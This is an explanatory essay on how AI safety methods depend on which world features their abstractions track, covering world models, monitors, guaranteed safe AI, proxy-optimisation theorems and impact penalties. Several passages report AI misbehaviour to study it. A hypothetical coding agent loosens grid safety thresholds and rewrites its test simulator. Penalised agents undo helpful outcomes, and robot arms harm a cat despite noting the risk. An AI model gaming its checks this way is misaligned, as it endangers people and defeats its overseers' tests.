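# Who decides which features of the world an AI's safety abstraction must track

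## Models, monitors and impact penalties, and what they leave out

Anyone who wants to check or limit what an AI system does has to work from a simplified description of the system's surroundings, which computer scientists call an abstraction. It includes some features of the world, such as the position of a robot's arm or whether a door is open, and leaves out the rest. A safety method cannot reliably protect what its abstraction leaves out, so it matters a great deal who chooses the features and how. The choice is partly technical, but it also involves judging which harms are worth preventing, and people who live or work near the system may judge differently from the people who built it.

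In *Look Before You Jump In*, Chang, Yang and colleagues (2026) put AI models in control of a simulated robot arm and gave them instructions in scenes where obeying would do harm. In one scene, the instruction is "Close the microwave" and a cat sits in the path of the door. When only asked about the risk, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra answered that closing the door near the cat was risky. But when it controlled the arm, it hit the cat despite planning to avoid it.

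In that episode, the model's representation of the scene included the cat, but the motion went wrong. The researchers tested twelve agents of this type, and in about half of the episodes that ended in harm, the agent never mentioned the victim or the hazard. The agents wrote only a short thought after choosing their actions, so they may have noticed dangers they didn't mention. Harm was most common when the instruction sounded innocent and only the camera image showed the danger.

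Suppose an engineer adds a safety check to the arm that uses four facts: the angle of the microwave door, the position of the gripper, whether a cup is inside, and whether the microwave is running. The check blocks any motion that would knock over the cup or jam the gripper in the door. A kitchen with a cat in the way and a kitchen without one can produce the same four facts, so the check allows the same motions in both, however carefully the engineer has tested the code. If the engineer leaves out the door's angle, the check cannot distinguish an open microwave from a closed one and will let the arm swing into the open door.

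### Features, states and abstractions

A feature is one describable aspect of the world, such as the angle of a door or the presence of a cat. A state is the condition of the world at one moment, which a model represents by giving a value to every feature on its list. An abstraction is a function φ that turns a detailed state s into a coarser one, φ(s), by keeping some features and discarding the rest. If s and s′ differ only in discarded features, then φ(s) = φ(s′), and any check that takes φ(s) as its input must treat the two states alike, however much computing power it has. Choosing whether to track a feature is a relevance judgement, and theorists can state exactly when some such judgements are harmless.

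A safety abstraction cannot track every feature of the world. Thirty yes-or-no features already produce more than a billion possible states, and a real kitchen has far more than thirty. Arturo Rosenblueth and Norbert Wiener, two founders of cybernetics, made the same point about science in general, writing that no substantial part of the universe can be "grasped and controlled without abstraction" (quoted in Today in Science History's *Science Quotes by Arturo Rosenblueth*).

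Smith (1985) argues in *The Limits of Correctness* that computers act in the full world on the basis of a partial description of it. A model for prescribing drugs should include the patient's weight and can ignore the patient's taste in music, and a model that ignored nothing would be useless. But the drug acts on the whole patient, including the features the model omits. Such omissions routinely cause small failures. For example, traffic lights that detect cars by their metal often miss cyclists because bicycles contain too little iron.

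*Avoiding Negative Side Effects due to Incomplete Knowledge of AI Systems* (Saisubramanian, Zilberstein and Kamar, 2020) describes a robot vacuum cleaner in Florida that ran over animal faeces and kept cleaning, smearing the mess around the house. Another, in South Korea, locked onto the hair of a woman asleep on the floor. The hair problem emerged only once the product was in use in Asia, which suggests that the designers had not accounted for people sleeping on the floor. Saisubramanian and colleagues call incomplete models inevitable, whether people write them by hand or machines learn them from data.

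### Where the choice arises

Relevance judgements enter AI safety through three sorts of tool.

A **world model** is a mathematical description of how an AI system's actions change its surroundings. Engineers pair it with a safety specification, which states precisely which outcomes or behaviours are acceptable, and a verifier, which checks whether the system meets the specification inside the model. If the model omits a feature needed to represent some harm, the verifier can certify a plan that causes it. *Towards Safe World Models* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 163 works on the subject, warns that a planner may report no violations and still be unsafe if the model omits the relevant event.

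The omission is often unintentional. Many current world models learn their own internal description of the world, and some learn only what helps with the task. MuZero, a planning system that Wang and colleagues discuss, predicts rewards and values without reconstructing what it observes. Such a model can represent two situations identically because they lead to the same reward, even if they differ in a variable that separates a safe action from an unsafe one. Wang and colleagues therefore distinguish task sufficiency from safety sufficiency. Whoever wrote the reward in effect decided which features matter, quite possibly without noticing. Zou (2026) finds a similar gap from a safety engineering perspective in *What Today’s “World Models” Can and Cannot Tell Us About Safety*, where operating assumptions and safety constraints often remain outside the learned model altogether.

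A **monitor** watches a running system or its surroundings and raises an alarm when a listed condition occurs. If a feature is missing from its model, the monitor can stay silent during a real danger or raise a false alarm. Smith recounts a famous false alarm from 5 October 1960, when the American early-warning station at Thule, Greenland, reported a large contingent of Soviet missiles heading for the United States. The moon had risen and was reflecting the radar signals, and the designers had not allowed for it. The people who met to assess the threat decided against a counter-attack, partly because the system was new and partly because Khrushchev was in New York. Khrushchev's whereabouts were an informative feature that the people at the meeting knew about but the radar system's model left out.

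An **impact penalty** is a term that designers add to an agent's objective to discourage side effects, which are changes the agent causes that are not part of its assigned goal. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah et al., 2016) gives the example of a robot that earns reward for moving a box across a room and knocks over a vase on the way. An objective that covers only the box "implicitly expresses indifference" to everything else. Designers can't list every possible side effect in advance, so they penalise change in general. The simplest version penalises the distance d(s, s₀) between the present state s and the initial state s₀.

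If a feature is missing from the state, changes to it add nothing to that distance, so the agent can make them without penalty. The designer doesn't have to list everything fragile, but the fragile things must still be somewhere in the state. Amodei and colleagues point out that the penalty depends heavily on how the state is described. A spinning fan is a constant environment if the description contains "the fan is on", but a constantly changing one if it contains the angle of the blades. Learning from feedback does not remove the difficulty by itself. *Mitigating Negative Side Effects via Environment Shaping* (2021) observes that earlier learning methods assume the state representation already has all the necessary features, whereas in practice the designer may have included only those the task needs. Its example is a robot that pushes a box over a rug the designer didn't think to model.

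### Guaranteed safe AI

The most ambitious use of world models is guaranteed safe AI, a framework that David Dalrymple, Joar Skalse and colleagues proposed in 2024 and that ARIA, a British public research funder, took up in its own programme. Testing shows only that a system behaved well in the cases tried. Dalrymple and colleagues want a quantitative guarantee, for instance that the probability of a specified harm stays below some number, with a proof certificate that others can audit. The world model, the specification and the verifier together produce this guarantee.

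Their Definition 3.1 attaches a condition to each component. The safety specification should correspond to society's criteria for acceptable risk, which should ideally come from collective deliberation. The world model has to cover all of the AI system's effects that are relevant to the specification. The verifier has to guarantee that the system satisfies the specification relative to the world model.

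Under this condition, the world model must include whatever is relevant to the specification, which may not be everything important. This makes the modeller's job well defined, but leaves the harder job of deciding what matters to the people who write the specification. They can only specify things that have occurred to them. If nobody in the deliberation thinks of animals near a microwave door, the specification will not mention animals, and a world model that leaves out a cat will still meet the condition.

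Dalrymple and colleagues also rank world models by the assurance they offer. The lowest level has no explicit model and leaves assumptions about the surroundings unstated. An opaque simulator learned from data ranks a little higher. Above it are probabilistic causal models, which spell out what influences what and which domain experts have fully audited. Models formally verified as sound abstractions of the laws of physics are near the top, but they are a long way off for most purposes. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025), which lists guaranteed safety by design among its research areas, says they "remain challenging to construct".

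Moving up these levels mostly makes the model more accurate about whatever it already contains. An expert audit may turn up a missing feature if it lies within the expert's field. Verification against physics can show that the model does not misdescribe the door's motion, but in mechanics a cat and a cushion are both soft obstacles, and physical laws don't determine which of them is worth protecting.

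Smith had explained decades earlier why a proof cannot close this gap. A proof of correctness shows that a program meets its specification, but people write both in terms of the same model, so the proof does not address how the model relates to the world. Smith's example is a factoring program whose specification asks for numbers A and B such that A × B = C. Given 14, the program returns 1 and 14, which satisfies the specification but is useless. Even if the specification excludes 1, the program can return −1 and −14. Smith thought "correctness" was a misleading name for what such proofs establish and proposed "relative consistency" instead.

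The same dependence appears in a more recent guarantee, which Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2024), in *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?*, derive within the framework of Dalrymple and colleagues. Their system considers many theories of how the world works, gives each a starting probability, and updates the probabilities as data Z come in. For a proposed action in a context x, it picks out the theory τ̃ that scores highest when one multiplies its current probability by the probability of harm it predicts. Write H = 1 for "harm occurs" and τ* for the true theory. With enough data, drawn independently from a fixed source,

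P(H = 1 | x, τ*, Z) ≤ P(H = 1 | x, τ̃, Z).

A theory that is cautious and still plausible gives an upper bound on the real risk, and a guardrail can block any action whose bound is too high. A second version of the result does not assume independent data, and it holds with a chosen probability rather than with certainty.

Both versions require the true theory to be among the candidates and to start with a probability above zero. If no candidate includes a cat, none is true of a kitchen that has one. Probability then tends to concentrate on the theories that best predict the data, and such a theory could predict the door's swing very well while assigning no harm to it. Bengio and colleagues' experiment met the requirement by design. It was a game with ten options whose payoffs depended on one of 1,024 hidden settings, and the agent began by giving all 1,024 equal weight, but an agent in a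 kitchen would have no such list. The derivation also assumes that someone has specified what harm is, and the paper leaves open how to turn a plain-language account of harm into a usable variable.

Researchers are trying to make the gap between model and world measurable. *Foundation World Models for Agents that Learn, Verify, and Adapt Reliably* (2026) argues for agents that learn a predictive model and build a symbolic abstraction of it as they go, and cites work on learning models with measurable abstraction error. This would be real progress on accuracy, but someone still has to choose the quantity whose error is measured.

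### What the system can affect, what matters, and who may say

In disputes about a missing feature, people tend to conflate three questions: whether the system can affect the feature, whether that effect matters, and who has the authority to decide that it matters.

Whether a microwave door can reach a cat is a question of cause and effect, which a tape measure can largely answer. But better sensors do not help decide whether hitting the cat counts as a harm. Saisubramanian and colleagues give the example of a robot that scratches a wall while it works. The robot may detect the scratch but have no information that anybody minds.

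Authority is a separate question. If a correct program is one that does what was intended, Smith asks, "whose intent matters?" Smith illustrates the problem with a chain of delegation. The people want peace, and the President takes that to require a strong defence. The defence department takes a strong defence to require nuclear weapons, and the weapons' designers ask for radar monitoring. Several steps later, a technician is writing a program that responds to the difference between two volts and four volts on a wire.

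The hazard list behind the microwave scene contains answers to all three questions. Chang and colleagues started with 57 candidate hazards, drawn from a British housing standard, an international guide to child safety and home-insurance surveys, and kept 17. They removed theft and structural collapse because the arm cannot cause them, which is an answer about what the system can affect. They removed gas leaks and chemical burns because objects in the simulator have no temperature, contents or damage state. They dropped hygiene entirely because the simulator cannot show dirt on a surface. The benchmark would therefore count no harm if the arm wiped a chopping board with a filthy cloth, even though nobody had decided that hygiene was unimportant.

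The housing standard and the child-safety guide list only causes of injury to people, so the cat was included on other grounds. The researchers included property damage because another international standard counts it as harm. Records from an animal poison centre support the inclusion of pet poisoning, but the researchers added pets to every other category themselves, including collisions with microwave doors. Three annotators later reviewed 376 pairs of scene and instruction and agreed with the researchers every time about which were harmful. They were asked only about those scenes, not about the hazards that had been dropped from the list.

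## What makes a feature relevant, and when it is safe to ignore one

People can mean three different things when they call a feature relevant. Take a computer that opens and closes a sluice gate on a river, using a model that tracks the water level in a town downstream.

Rainfall in the hills is relevant because it helps predict the town's water level. The computer can't change the rain, and nobody in town cares how wet the hills are for its own sake. Silt on an unused stretch of the river bed is relevant only because the gate can shift it. In this example, the silt doesn't affect the town's water level. The gravel where trout spawn is relevant because anglers have reason to care about it, and they would even if the gate were too far away to affect it. Its condition doesn't help predict a flood.

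A sudden release of water through a dam's gate can wash fish eggs out of the gravel. The gate does harm only when it changes something that somebody has reason to care about, so a feature must meet both conditions to be directly relevant. Other features matter indirectly because they help predict the ones that do. An engineer who wants to keep a town dry must track the rain, because otherwise the model will get the water level wrong.

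This gives a first rule for safe omission. Engineers can leave out a feature if it doesn't help predict any outcome they track, and either the system can't change it or nobody has reason to care about the change. The rule lets them leave out the silt, but not the rain, because it helps predict an outcome they track, or the gravel, because the gate can damage it and anglers would mind.

### Merging states without losing predictions

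Computer scientists have worked out the part of this rule that concerns prediction. They usually describe the world as a Markov decision process, which consists of states, actions, a reward R(s, a) for taking action a in state s, and a probability P(s′ | s, a) that the next state will be s′. Li, Walsh and Littman (2006), in *Towards a Unified Theory of State Abstraction for MDPs*, brought the abstractions that researchers had proposed for such processes into a single scheme, and *Transferring State Abstractions Between MDPs* reviews its five main types. The strictest merges two states only when the difference between them affects neither the reward nor what happens next. In symbols, φ(s₁) = φ(s₂) only if, for every action a and every abstract state x,

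R(s₁, a) = R(s₂, a) and Σ P(s′ | s₁, a) = Σ P(s′ | s₂, a),

where each sum runs over the detailed states s′ that φ maps to x. *Model-Based Reinforcement Learning with State Abstraction* (2022) gives this condition two names, bisimulation and model irrelevance. *On the relation of bisimulation, model irrelevance, and corresponding regret bounds* separates them, because model irrelevance implies bisimulation but the reverse does not hold, so bisimulation can merge more states.

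Suppose the command "close" shuts a microwave door with probability 0.95 when the path is clear and never when something blocks it, and the reward depends only on whether the door is shut. The model must record whether the path is clear. It can ignore the colour of the kitchen tiles, since two kitchens that differ only in their tiles give the same reward and the same chance of the door shutting. For the same reason, it can treat a cat and a cushion in the doorway as the same obstacle.

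Dean and Givan's *Model Minimization in Markov Decision Processes* gives an algorithm that does the merging automatically. It takes any division of the states into blocks and refines it until, for each action, all the states in a block have the same probability of moving to each other block. The result is the coarsest refinement with that property. But it depends on the starting blocks, which a person has to choose unless nature somehow marks out the right ones. If the engineer starts with a single block that holds every state, each action leads from that block back to itself with probability 1, so the algorithm splits nothing and the model doesn't distinguish between any states. If the starting blocks are "door shut" and "door open", the algorithm also tracks whether the path is clear. It tracks the cat once "cat hurt" is among the starting blocks.

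Even if a wet floor lowers the probability only from 0.95 to 0.949, the exact test requires keeping the wetness of the floor. *Near Optimal Behavior via Approximate State Abstraction* (Abel, Hershkowitz and Littman, 2017) therefore studies abstractions that merge states that are only nearly alike. These methods measure the resulting loss in reward, so a harm that the reward omits doesn't count as a loss. Jong and Stone note that the usual test for ignoring a feature also requires the true model of the environment. A designer who had that model would have much less need for the test. They suggest discovering abstractions in easy problems and carrying them over to hard ones.

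A safety guarantee doesn't require a model that matches the world exactly. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) defines a "sound abstraction", which must allow for everything the world can do but may also allow for more. If the world moves one step from a real state, the new state, described in the model's terms, must be among the states the model can reach in one step from its description of the original state.

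In symbols, let f: X → ΔX be the real dynamics, which take each state in X to a probability distribution over next states. Let g: A → ΔA be the model's dynamics on a set A of abstract states, and let a: X → 𝒫A give, for each real state, the set of abstract states that describe it. The abstraction is sound if

f ∘ a ⪯ a ∘ g,

reading each composition from left to right and ⪯ as "is covered by". A model in which the microwave door may stop at any angle is sound, if vague. A model in which anything at all may happen is sound too, but useless, because a verifier can't certify any plan against it.

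Soundness prevents false reassurance only about the features in A. If A contains only the angle of the door, a sound model can support a correct proof about the door regardless of what happens to the cat.

### The circle between specification and model

In guaranteed safe AI, the safety specification is supposed to settle which features belong in the world model, so an engineer needs the specification to build the model. But the engineer also needs the model to write the specification, which Dalrymple and colleagues say "is expressed in terms of the world model". They formally define a specification as a function ψ: Π × M → [0, 1] that takes a policy (a rule for choosing actions) and a world model and returns a number. If the model merges a kitchen with a cat and a kitchen without one, no such function can treat the two differently.

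In practice engineers go back and forth between the specification and the model, and this does help. Suppose the specification at first requires only that the door never jam the gripper. The model then must include the door's angle and the gripper's position. When the door keeps stopping at forty degrees and nothing in the model explains why, the engineer adds a feature, "path blocked". A colleague sees the new feature, asks what might be blocking the path, thinks of pets, and adds a clause about animals to the specification. The model now must also distinguish animals from objects, such as a cat from a cushion.

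But the procedure didn't require anyone to ask the colleague's question. If an engineer adds "path blocked" and moves on, the model and the specification fit each other perfectly, and repeating the procedure would change neither. This fit is the "relative consistency" Smith described, and it doesn't prevent a cat from being injured.

Prediction errors do provide outside information, but mainly about missing predictors. When the sluice gate washes away trout eggs, the water level in town still matches the model's prediction, so there is no prediction error to reveal the loss. Someone has to check the gravel and care that the eggs are gone. Repeatedly revising the list of features avoids circularity only to the extent that it draws on accident reports, inspections and complaints from people who did not help write the original list.

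A planner can use a list of the features that make a state risky to decide where to model unlikely outcomes and where to ignore them. *Minimizing the Negative Side Effects of Planning with Reduced Models* (Saisubramanian and Zilberstein, 2019) gives the example of a robot on a pavement, which has a 0.1 probability of sliding into the street at high speed and 0.02 at low speed. To make planning faster, engineers often give such a robot a reduced model that ignores unlikely outcomes like sliding. The robot may then end up in the road and have to stop there to replan. The paper's method uses the full model wherever the estimated chance of reaching a risky state is high enough (0.25 in the experiments) and the reduced model elsewhere. In three test domains, this greatly reduced how often the agent had to replan in a risky state, without slowing the planning. A person still has to supply the features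 that make a state risky.

### What optimisation does to an unmentioned attribute

Omitting a feature may or may not lead to harm. The danger is greater when a system optimises hard, because it may be able to get more of what its objective includes by giving up something the objective leaves out. In *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2020) worked out when this is bound to happen. In their model, a human cares about L attributes of the world, and a robot pursues a proxy objective that includes J of them, with J < L. A state s is a list of L numbers. They make five assumptions.

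- The human's utility U(s) is continuous and strictly increasing in every attribute, so more of each is always better.
- A state is feasible only if C(s) ≤ 0, where the constraint function C is also continuous and strictly increasing in every attribute. All the attributes therefore compete for the same limited resources.
- Each attribute i has a lower bound bᵢ.
- The proxy Ũ is continuous and strictly increasing in the J attributes it mentions, it ignores the rest, and nobody changes it later.
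- The robot moves through feasible states and eventually pushes Ũ to its highest feasible value, or upwards without limit if there is no highest value.

Their first result is that if the robot settles in some final state, every attribute the proxy doesn't mention is at its lower bound there. If one were above its bound, the robot could lower it slightly and spend the freed resources on raising an attribute that the proxy does mention. The new state would be feasible and score higher on the proxy, so the robot would not have settled.

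This might not be so bad if the lower bounds are tolerable. The main theorem concerns what happens when they are not. Call optimisation u-costly if the human's utility ends up at or below u as the proxy approaches its highest value. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that the set

{s : C(s) ≤ 0 and U(s) ≥ u}

is compact for every number u if and only if the following holds: for every u, every proxy of the kind described and every unmentioned attribute k, there is a number B such that optimisation is u-costly whenever bₖ < B. In other words, however bad an outcome one names, the robot will eventually produce something at least as bad, provided that a single neglected attribute can fall far enough.

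To see why, suppose the set is compact, meaning that it is closed and doesn't stretch off to infinity. A continuous function on a compact set reaches a maximum, so among feasible states with utility of at least u, one has the highest proxy score. From that state the robot can again lower k and raise a mentioned attribute, as long as k's lower bound leaves room. This raises the proxy score above that of every feasible state with utility of at least u, so a robot that keeps improving its score must leave those states for good. For the other direction, Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell assume that the set is not compact for some u. They then construct a proxy and a path for the robot on which the proxy rises as far as it can while the human's utility keeps returning to u or higher.

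The compactness condition means, roughly, that any change to the world becomes either impossible or bad if taken far enough. Diminishing returns will usually produce this. *Against Proxy Optimization* (Neth, 2026) gives an example without diminishing returns. Two features satisfy x + y ≤ 5, true utility is x + 2y, and the proxy is y. For each unit of x the robot gives up, it gains a unit of y, which is worth twice as much, so the trade never turns bad and maximising the proxy does no harm.

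Another of Neth's examples shows how lower bounds on the features affect the outcome. The constraint is 2ˣ + 2ʸ ≤ 20, true utility is x + y, the proxy is x, and neither feature can go below zero. The robot ends with y at 0 and x at about 4.25, so true utility is also about 4.25. That is a loss for someone who started at (3, 3), with a total of 6, and a small gain for someone who started at (2, 2), with a total of 4. If y can instead fall as far as −10, the robot takes it all the way down to gain another 0.07 of x, and the total drops to about −5.7.

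### A worked example

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell illustrate their model with a content recommendation system. The designer cares about ad revenue (A), the quality of engagement (B), the diversity of content (C) and the well-being of the community (D), and utility is A + B + C + D. Users' attention is finite, so A² + B² + C² + D² can't exceed 100. Revenue is easy to measure and well-being is extremely hard to measure, so the designer puts only A and B into the proxy. We also assume that no attribute can fall below zero and that the system starts at (2, 2, 6, 6). The table follows one possible path, along which A and B rise together while C and D fall together.

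| State (A, B, C, D) | Proxy A + B | True total |
|---|---|---|
| Start: (2, 2, 6, 6) | 4 | 16 |
| Spare resources used up: (3.7, 3.7, 6, 6) | 7.5 | 19.5 |
| Best possible state: (5, 5, 5, 5) | 10 | 20 |
| Back to the starting total: (7, 7, 1, 1) | 14 | 16 |
| Highest proxy score: (7.1, 7.1, 0, 0) | 14.1 | 14.1 |

For most of this path, the designers are better off than when they began. The loss comes at the end, where gaining the last one per cent of the proxy score lowers true utility by nearly two points. The proxy score rises throughout, so anyone watching only that score would miss the loss.

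The example also shows that the first rule for safe omission was too simple. Suppose the designers add well-being to the proxy and leave out only diversity. The system then ends at about (5.8, 5.8, 0, 5.8), a total of 17.3, which is better than the start. By symmetry, leaving out only well-being also gives 17.3. Judged by the total, each feature is safe to omit while the other is tracked, but omitting both does harm. A designer who considers each feature separately can therefore be right that each is safe to omit and still end up with an unsafe list.

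Neth thinks compactness is the wrong condition for explaining this kind of harm. It is too weak, because a lower bound can still protect the human. It is also too strong, because it rules out any utility function with a worst possible value, and proxies can surely fail even when utility has one. Neth's replacement, Actual Balance, requires that some unmentioned feature starts above its minimum, and that every feasible state with that feature at its minimum is worse than the starting state. Together with the first result about lower bounds, this guarantees a loss.

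Actual Balance is easier to apply to a real case because it compares possible futures with the present, but Neth's wording of it does not cover the recommender. A state with no diversity can still total 17.3, as can one with no well-being, so neither feature passes the test alone, yet the system ends up below its starting point. The argument needs only that every feasible state with all the unmentioned features at their minimum is worse than the start. This holds for the recommender, since no such state totals more than 14.1.

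### Later results, and assumptions that fail in practice

A proxy can also fail when it includes every attribute the human cares about. *Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment* (Cross, Cymbalista and colleagues, 2026) extends the theorem to proxies that increase with all of these attributes but weigh them differently than the human does. It assumes a bounded set of feasible states, whose Pareto frontier consists of the states where raising one attribute means lowering another or leaving the set. A proxy of this kind that drives human value to η or below exists if and only if some state on the frontier is worth η or less to the human. In the paper's example, a restaurant agent values both the number of meals served and customer satisfaction, but gives up satisfaction completely to serve more meals.

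In the recommender example, a proxy that includes all four attributes but gives revenue ten times the weight of each of the others ends at a total of about 12.8, which is worse than leaving out diversity and well-being. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025) reports a similar result for small errors in reward. If a proxy is correct everywhere except that it gives a modest reward for reaching a stepping stone to the real goal, the policy that scores best on it can be to stay on the stepping stone.

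Cross and colleagues prove that such proxies exist, and they are clear that this does not make them likely. Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026), in *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, come closer to a claim about what designers can expect. They ask how much information about the designer's true reward r* a fixed proxy r̂ must carry for a highly capable agent to stay above a safety threshold. Their lower bound has the form

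I(r*; r̂) ≥ (1/p) × D.

Here p is the highest expected probability with which a capable agent could bring about any one chosen outcome, and D grows with how much better than an arbitrary objective the agent's objective must do to count as safe. They suggest that for a coding agent, a single outcome might take terabytes to describe, and a safe objective might have to cover millions or billions of outcomes.

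These figures depend on a severe assumption, that the agent can infer nothing about the value of one outcome from the value of another. A second theorem relaxes this by grouping outcomes into clusters of equal value, and Marklund and colleagues argue that the requirement would still be enormous. But people also generalise across clusters. Someone who learns that a door must not hit a cat will not need separate instruction about dogs. The bound is therefore more useful as evidence that designers can't finish a list of exclusions one failure at a time than as an estimate of the list's length.

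Several assumptions of the original theorem also fail in real systems, sometimes in the designers' favour. The robot in the theorem optimises completely, but real training usually stops earlier. Developers often keep a language model close to its original version while training it on a reward, or stop the training after a limited time. Marklund and colleagues prove that, under mild conditions, some proxy with very little information about the true reward improves on doing nothing if the optimisation is gentle enough. In the recommender example, stopping anywhere on the path before (7, 7, 1, 1) leaves the designers better off. But incomplete optimisation doesn't guarantee a good result. According to *When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (2026), a proxy that gives a middling score to a bad output can stall the model near that output.

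The assumption that all attributes compete is doubtful too. Removing fraudulent videos might help both revenue and well-being, and a recommender gains nothing by changing the colour of a user's kitchen. If lowering a feature frees nothing the system can use, the pressure the theorem describes is absent. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) likewise argues that the effect of optimising a proxy depends on the measure, the available choices and the environment. But harm does not require competition, since a robot arm can hit a cat even though it gains nothing by doing so.

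Safety specifications also differ from the theorem's proxy because Dalrymple and colleagues require that it be possible to satisfy them completely, so that the pressure to optimise can stop. A recommender whose target is A + B = 7 can reach it at (3.5, 3.5, 6, 6), for a total of 19. It can also reach the target at (3.5, 3.5, 0, 0), so a modest target removes the incentive to use up diversity and well-being but doesn't prevent the recommender from using them up carelessly.

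### Ways to omit a feature safely

Omitting features is safe, however hard the system optimises, if the proxy Ũ stays within a small ε of true utility U in every state the system can reach. Let x be the reachable state with the highest proxy score and y the one with the highest utility. Then U(x) ≥ Ũ(x) − ε ≥ Ũ(y) − ε ≥ U(y) − 2ε, so a system that maximises the proxy ends within 2ε of the highest utility it could reach. Designers can therefore drop a group of features if their combined effect on utility would be small even at the extremes the system could reach.

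A proxy that is close to people's values in most states can still be unsafe. Cross and colleagues give the example of a railway junction with four possible settings, one of which makes two trains crash. A proxy can score three settings exactly as people would and still give its highest score to the crash. Whether a proxy is close enough is therefore hard to check by sampling, and designers usually look for some other protection.

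**Features the system cannot affect.** If the robot leaves every unmentioned attribute unchanged, any gain in the proxy is a gain in true utility. With C and D fixed at 6, the recommender stops at a total of 19.5, half a point below the best possible. Impact penalties are meant to have a similar effect. Sometimes the system physically cannot affect a feature, such as the rain above the sluice gate, but the model may still need that feature to make predictions.

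Designers have trouble knowing which features an AI cannot affect. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell admit that it is hard to make a robot avoid affecting a "presumably large and unknown set of attributes". Marklund and colleagues imagine a coding agent that manages an electricity grid and earns reward for few outages and for passing tests in a simulator. It loosens the safety thresholds that trigger protective shutdowns, and then rewrites the simulator. Designers who had left the simulator's code out of their model because it was part of the test, not the grid, would have been wrong about what the agent could change. Designers need to reassess what a system can affect whenever it becomes more capable or gains access to new tools.

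Dalrymple and colleagues propose that where engineers can't predict something, such as human behaviour, the model should contain a set of possible behaviours and the verifier should check every one. They also show how to bound the risk from what the model leaves out or gets wrong. If the model is wrong with probability at most ε at each step, a plan proved safe for n steps is actually safe with probability at least (1 − ε)ⁿ. Over a thousand steps, this bound is 99.9 per cent if ε is one in a million, but only 37 per cent if ε is one in a thousand. Since some assumptions will fail during use, their self-driving car example includes monitors that check the assumptions and trigger a backup action when one fails.

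Wide bounds handle missing predictors well. They cover a pedestrian who might step out at any moment, even if nobody knows why pedestrians do so. But they don't add any outcome to the specification, and they soon leave nothing that a verifier can approve. In the extreme case, which Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell reach in their model, the human assumes nothing about how the robot treats unmentioned attributes, and the best worst-case choice is to switch it off immediately. To get any benefit from the robot, Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell have to assume it is "efficient", meaning that it lowers an unmentioned attribute only when this serves the proxy.

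If the robot is efficient, the human can also revise the proxy objective periodically as circumstances change. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell define the sensitivity of an attribute as (∂U/∂sᵢ) / (∂C/∂sᵢ), the utility gained per unit of resources spent on it. If the proxy contains the J most sensitive attributes, then any improvement in the proxy near the current state also improves the human's true utility. The human has to revise the proxy before the robot leaves that neighbourhood.

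In the recommender example, the sensitivity of each attribute is 1/(2sᵢ). At the start this is 1/4 for revenue and engagement and 1/12 for diversity and well-being, so the designers were right to choose revenue and engagement. The four sensitivities are equal at (5, 5, 5, 5), and beyond that point the neglected attributes matter more. Designers who stopped optimizing or revised the proxy there would keep the full 20 points.

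To do this, designers would have to measure the sensitivity of community well-being, a feature they left out because they couldn't measure it. Neth makes this objection and considers a less demanding rule, which is to stop whenever things seem to be getting worse. Designers would then only need to judge the direction of change, but effects may be delayed or have other causes, and the system has to allow people to switch it off. Designers also can't set the stopping point in advance if *Take Goodhart Seriously* (2025) is right that nobody can predict when optimising a proxy will turn harmful.

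Even so, revision is the most promising of these protections against features that nobody thought of, because it is the only one that provides a regular opportunity to add them. The formal guarantee doesn't cover such features, because the theorem assumes that the human knows all L attributes from the beginning and just can't put them all into the proxy. The designers of a sluice gate may never have heard of the trout. Whether revision helps then depends on who gets to look at the river before the next version of the objective, and whether the designers listen to them.

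## Impact penalties: which changes to the world count

An impact penalty might protect the trout eggs even if the sluice gate's designers don't know about the trout. If the controller loses points for any large change to the river, it has a reason to leave the gravel alone. In *Low Impact Artificial Intelligences*, Armstrong and Levinstein (2017) hoped the same approach could work for very powerful AI. They wanted to define "low impact" once, for every goal, instead of continually adding clauses like "and don't kill anyone" to an AI's goal. An AI told to make paperclips would then make a few more paperclips and otherwise leave the world as it was.

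Someone still has to define what counts as a large change, and the hope behind impact penalties depends on whether they can do so without first working out what is valuable.

### Baseline, deviation measure and weight

Most proposals fit a general form that Lindner, Matoba and Meulemans (2021), in *Challenges for Using Impact Regularizers to Avoid Negative Side Effects*, use to compare them. At each time t the agent receives

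r(sₜ) − λ · d(sₜ, bₜ),

where r is the reward the designer wrote for the task and sₜ is the present state. The baseline bₜ is the state to compare it with, the deviation measure d gives the distance between the two, and the weight λ sets how much that distance costs. The designer chooses all three.

The choice of baseline determines which events count as the agent's doing. *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability* (Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues, 2018) illustrates this with a sushi restaurant where a conveyor belt carries a dish towards a hungry customer. If the baseline is the starting state, an eaten dish counts as a deviation, so the agent takes the sushi off the belt to prevent it.

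A designer can avoid this by comparing the present with what would have happened if the agent had done nothing from the start, but that creates another problem. Suppose an agent earns a reward for lifting a vase off a belt before it falls. The vase would have broken without the agent, so an intact vase counts as a deviation. To remove that deviation, the agent puts the vase back on the belt after collecting its reward.

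*Conservative Agency* (Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli, 2019) therefore compares each action only with doing nothing at that moment, a baseline known as stepwise inaction. The agent then has no incentive to undo the effects of its earlier actions, even when people would want it to. Lindner and colleagues describe a robot that opens the front door to go shopping, where the wind will knock over a vase unless the robot shuts the door. The robot receives the penalty for the vase when it opens the door, and shutting the door doesn't reduce that penalty. Inaction can also be harmful. If an agent driving on a winding road does nothing, the car crashes. Krakovna and colleagues point out that the agent would then receive no penalty for spilling coffee in the car, since the coffee would have spilled anyway.

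### Twenty billion questions

The designer's idea of what matters has the most influence in deviation measures. Every action rearranges atoms, and the differences spread, so a measure that counted everything would assign every action an enormous impact. Armstrong and Levinstein address this, under the heading "Twenty billion questions", by describing the world with a huge list of coarse facts. Their examples are the air pressure in Dhaka, the average night-time brightness at the South Pole, the rotation speed of Jupiter's moon Io and the closing numbers of the Shanghai stock exchange.

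Let X be the event that someone switches the AI on, ¬X the event that it stays off, and V(w) the list of values these facts take in a possible world w. Worlds with the same list fall into the same cell. The penalty is

R = max over w of |P(V(w) | X) − P(V(w) | ¬X)|,

the largest difference that switching on the AI makes to the probability of any cell. Nobody needs to measure the facts, because the AI estimates the probabilities itself.

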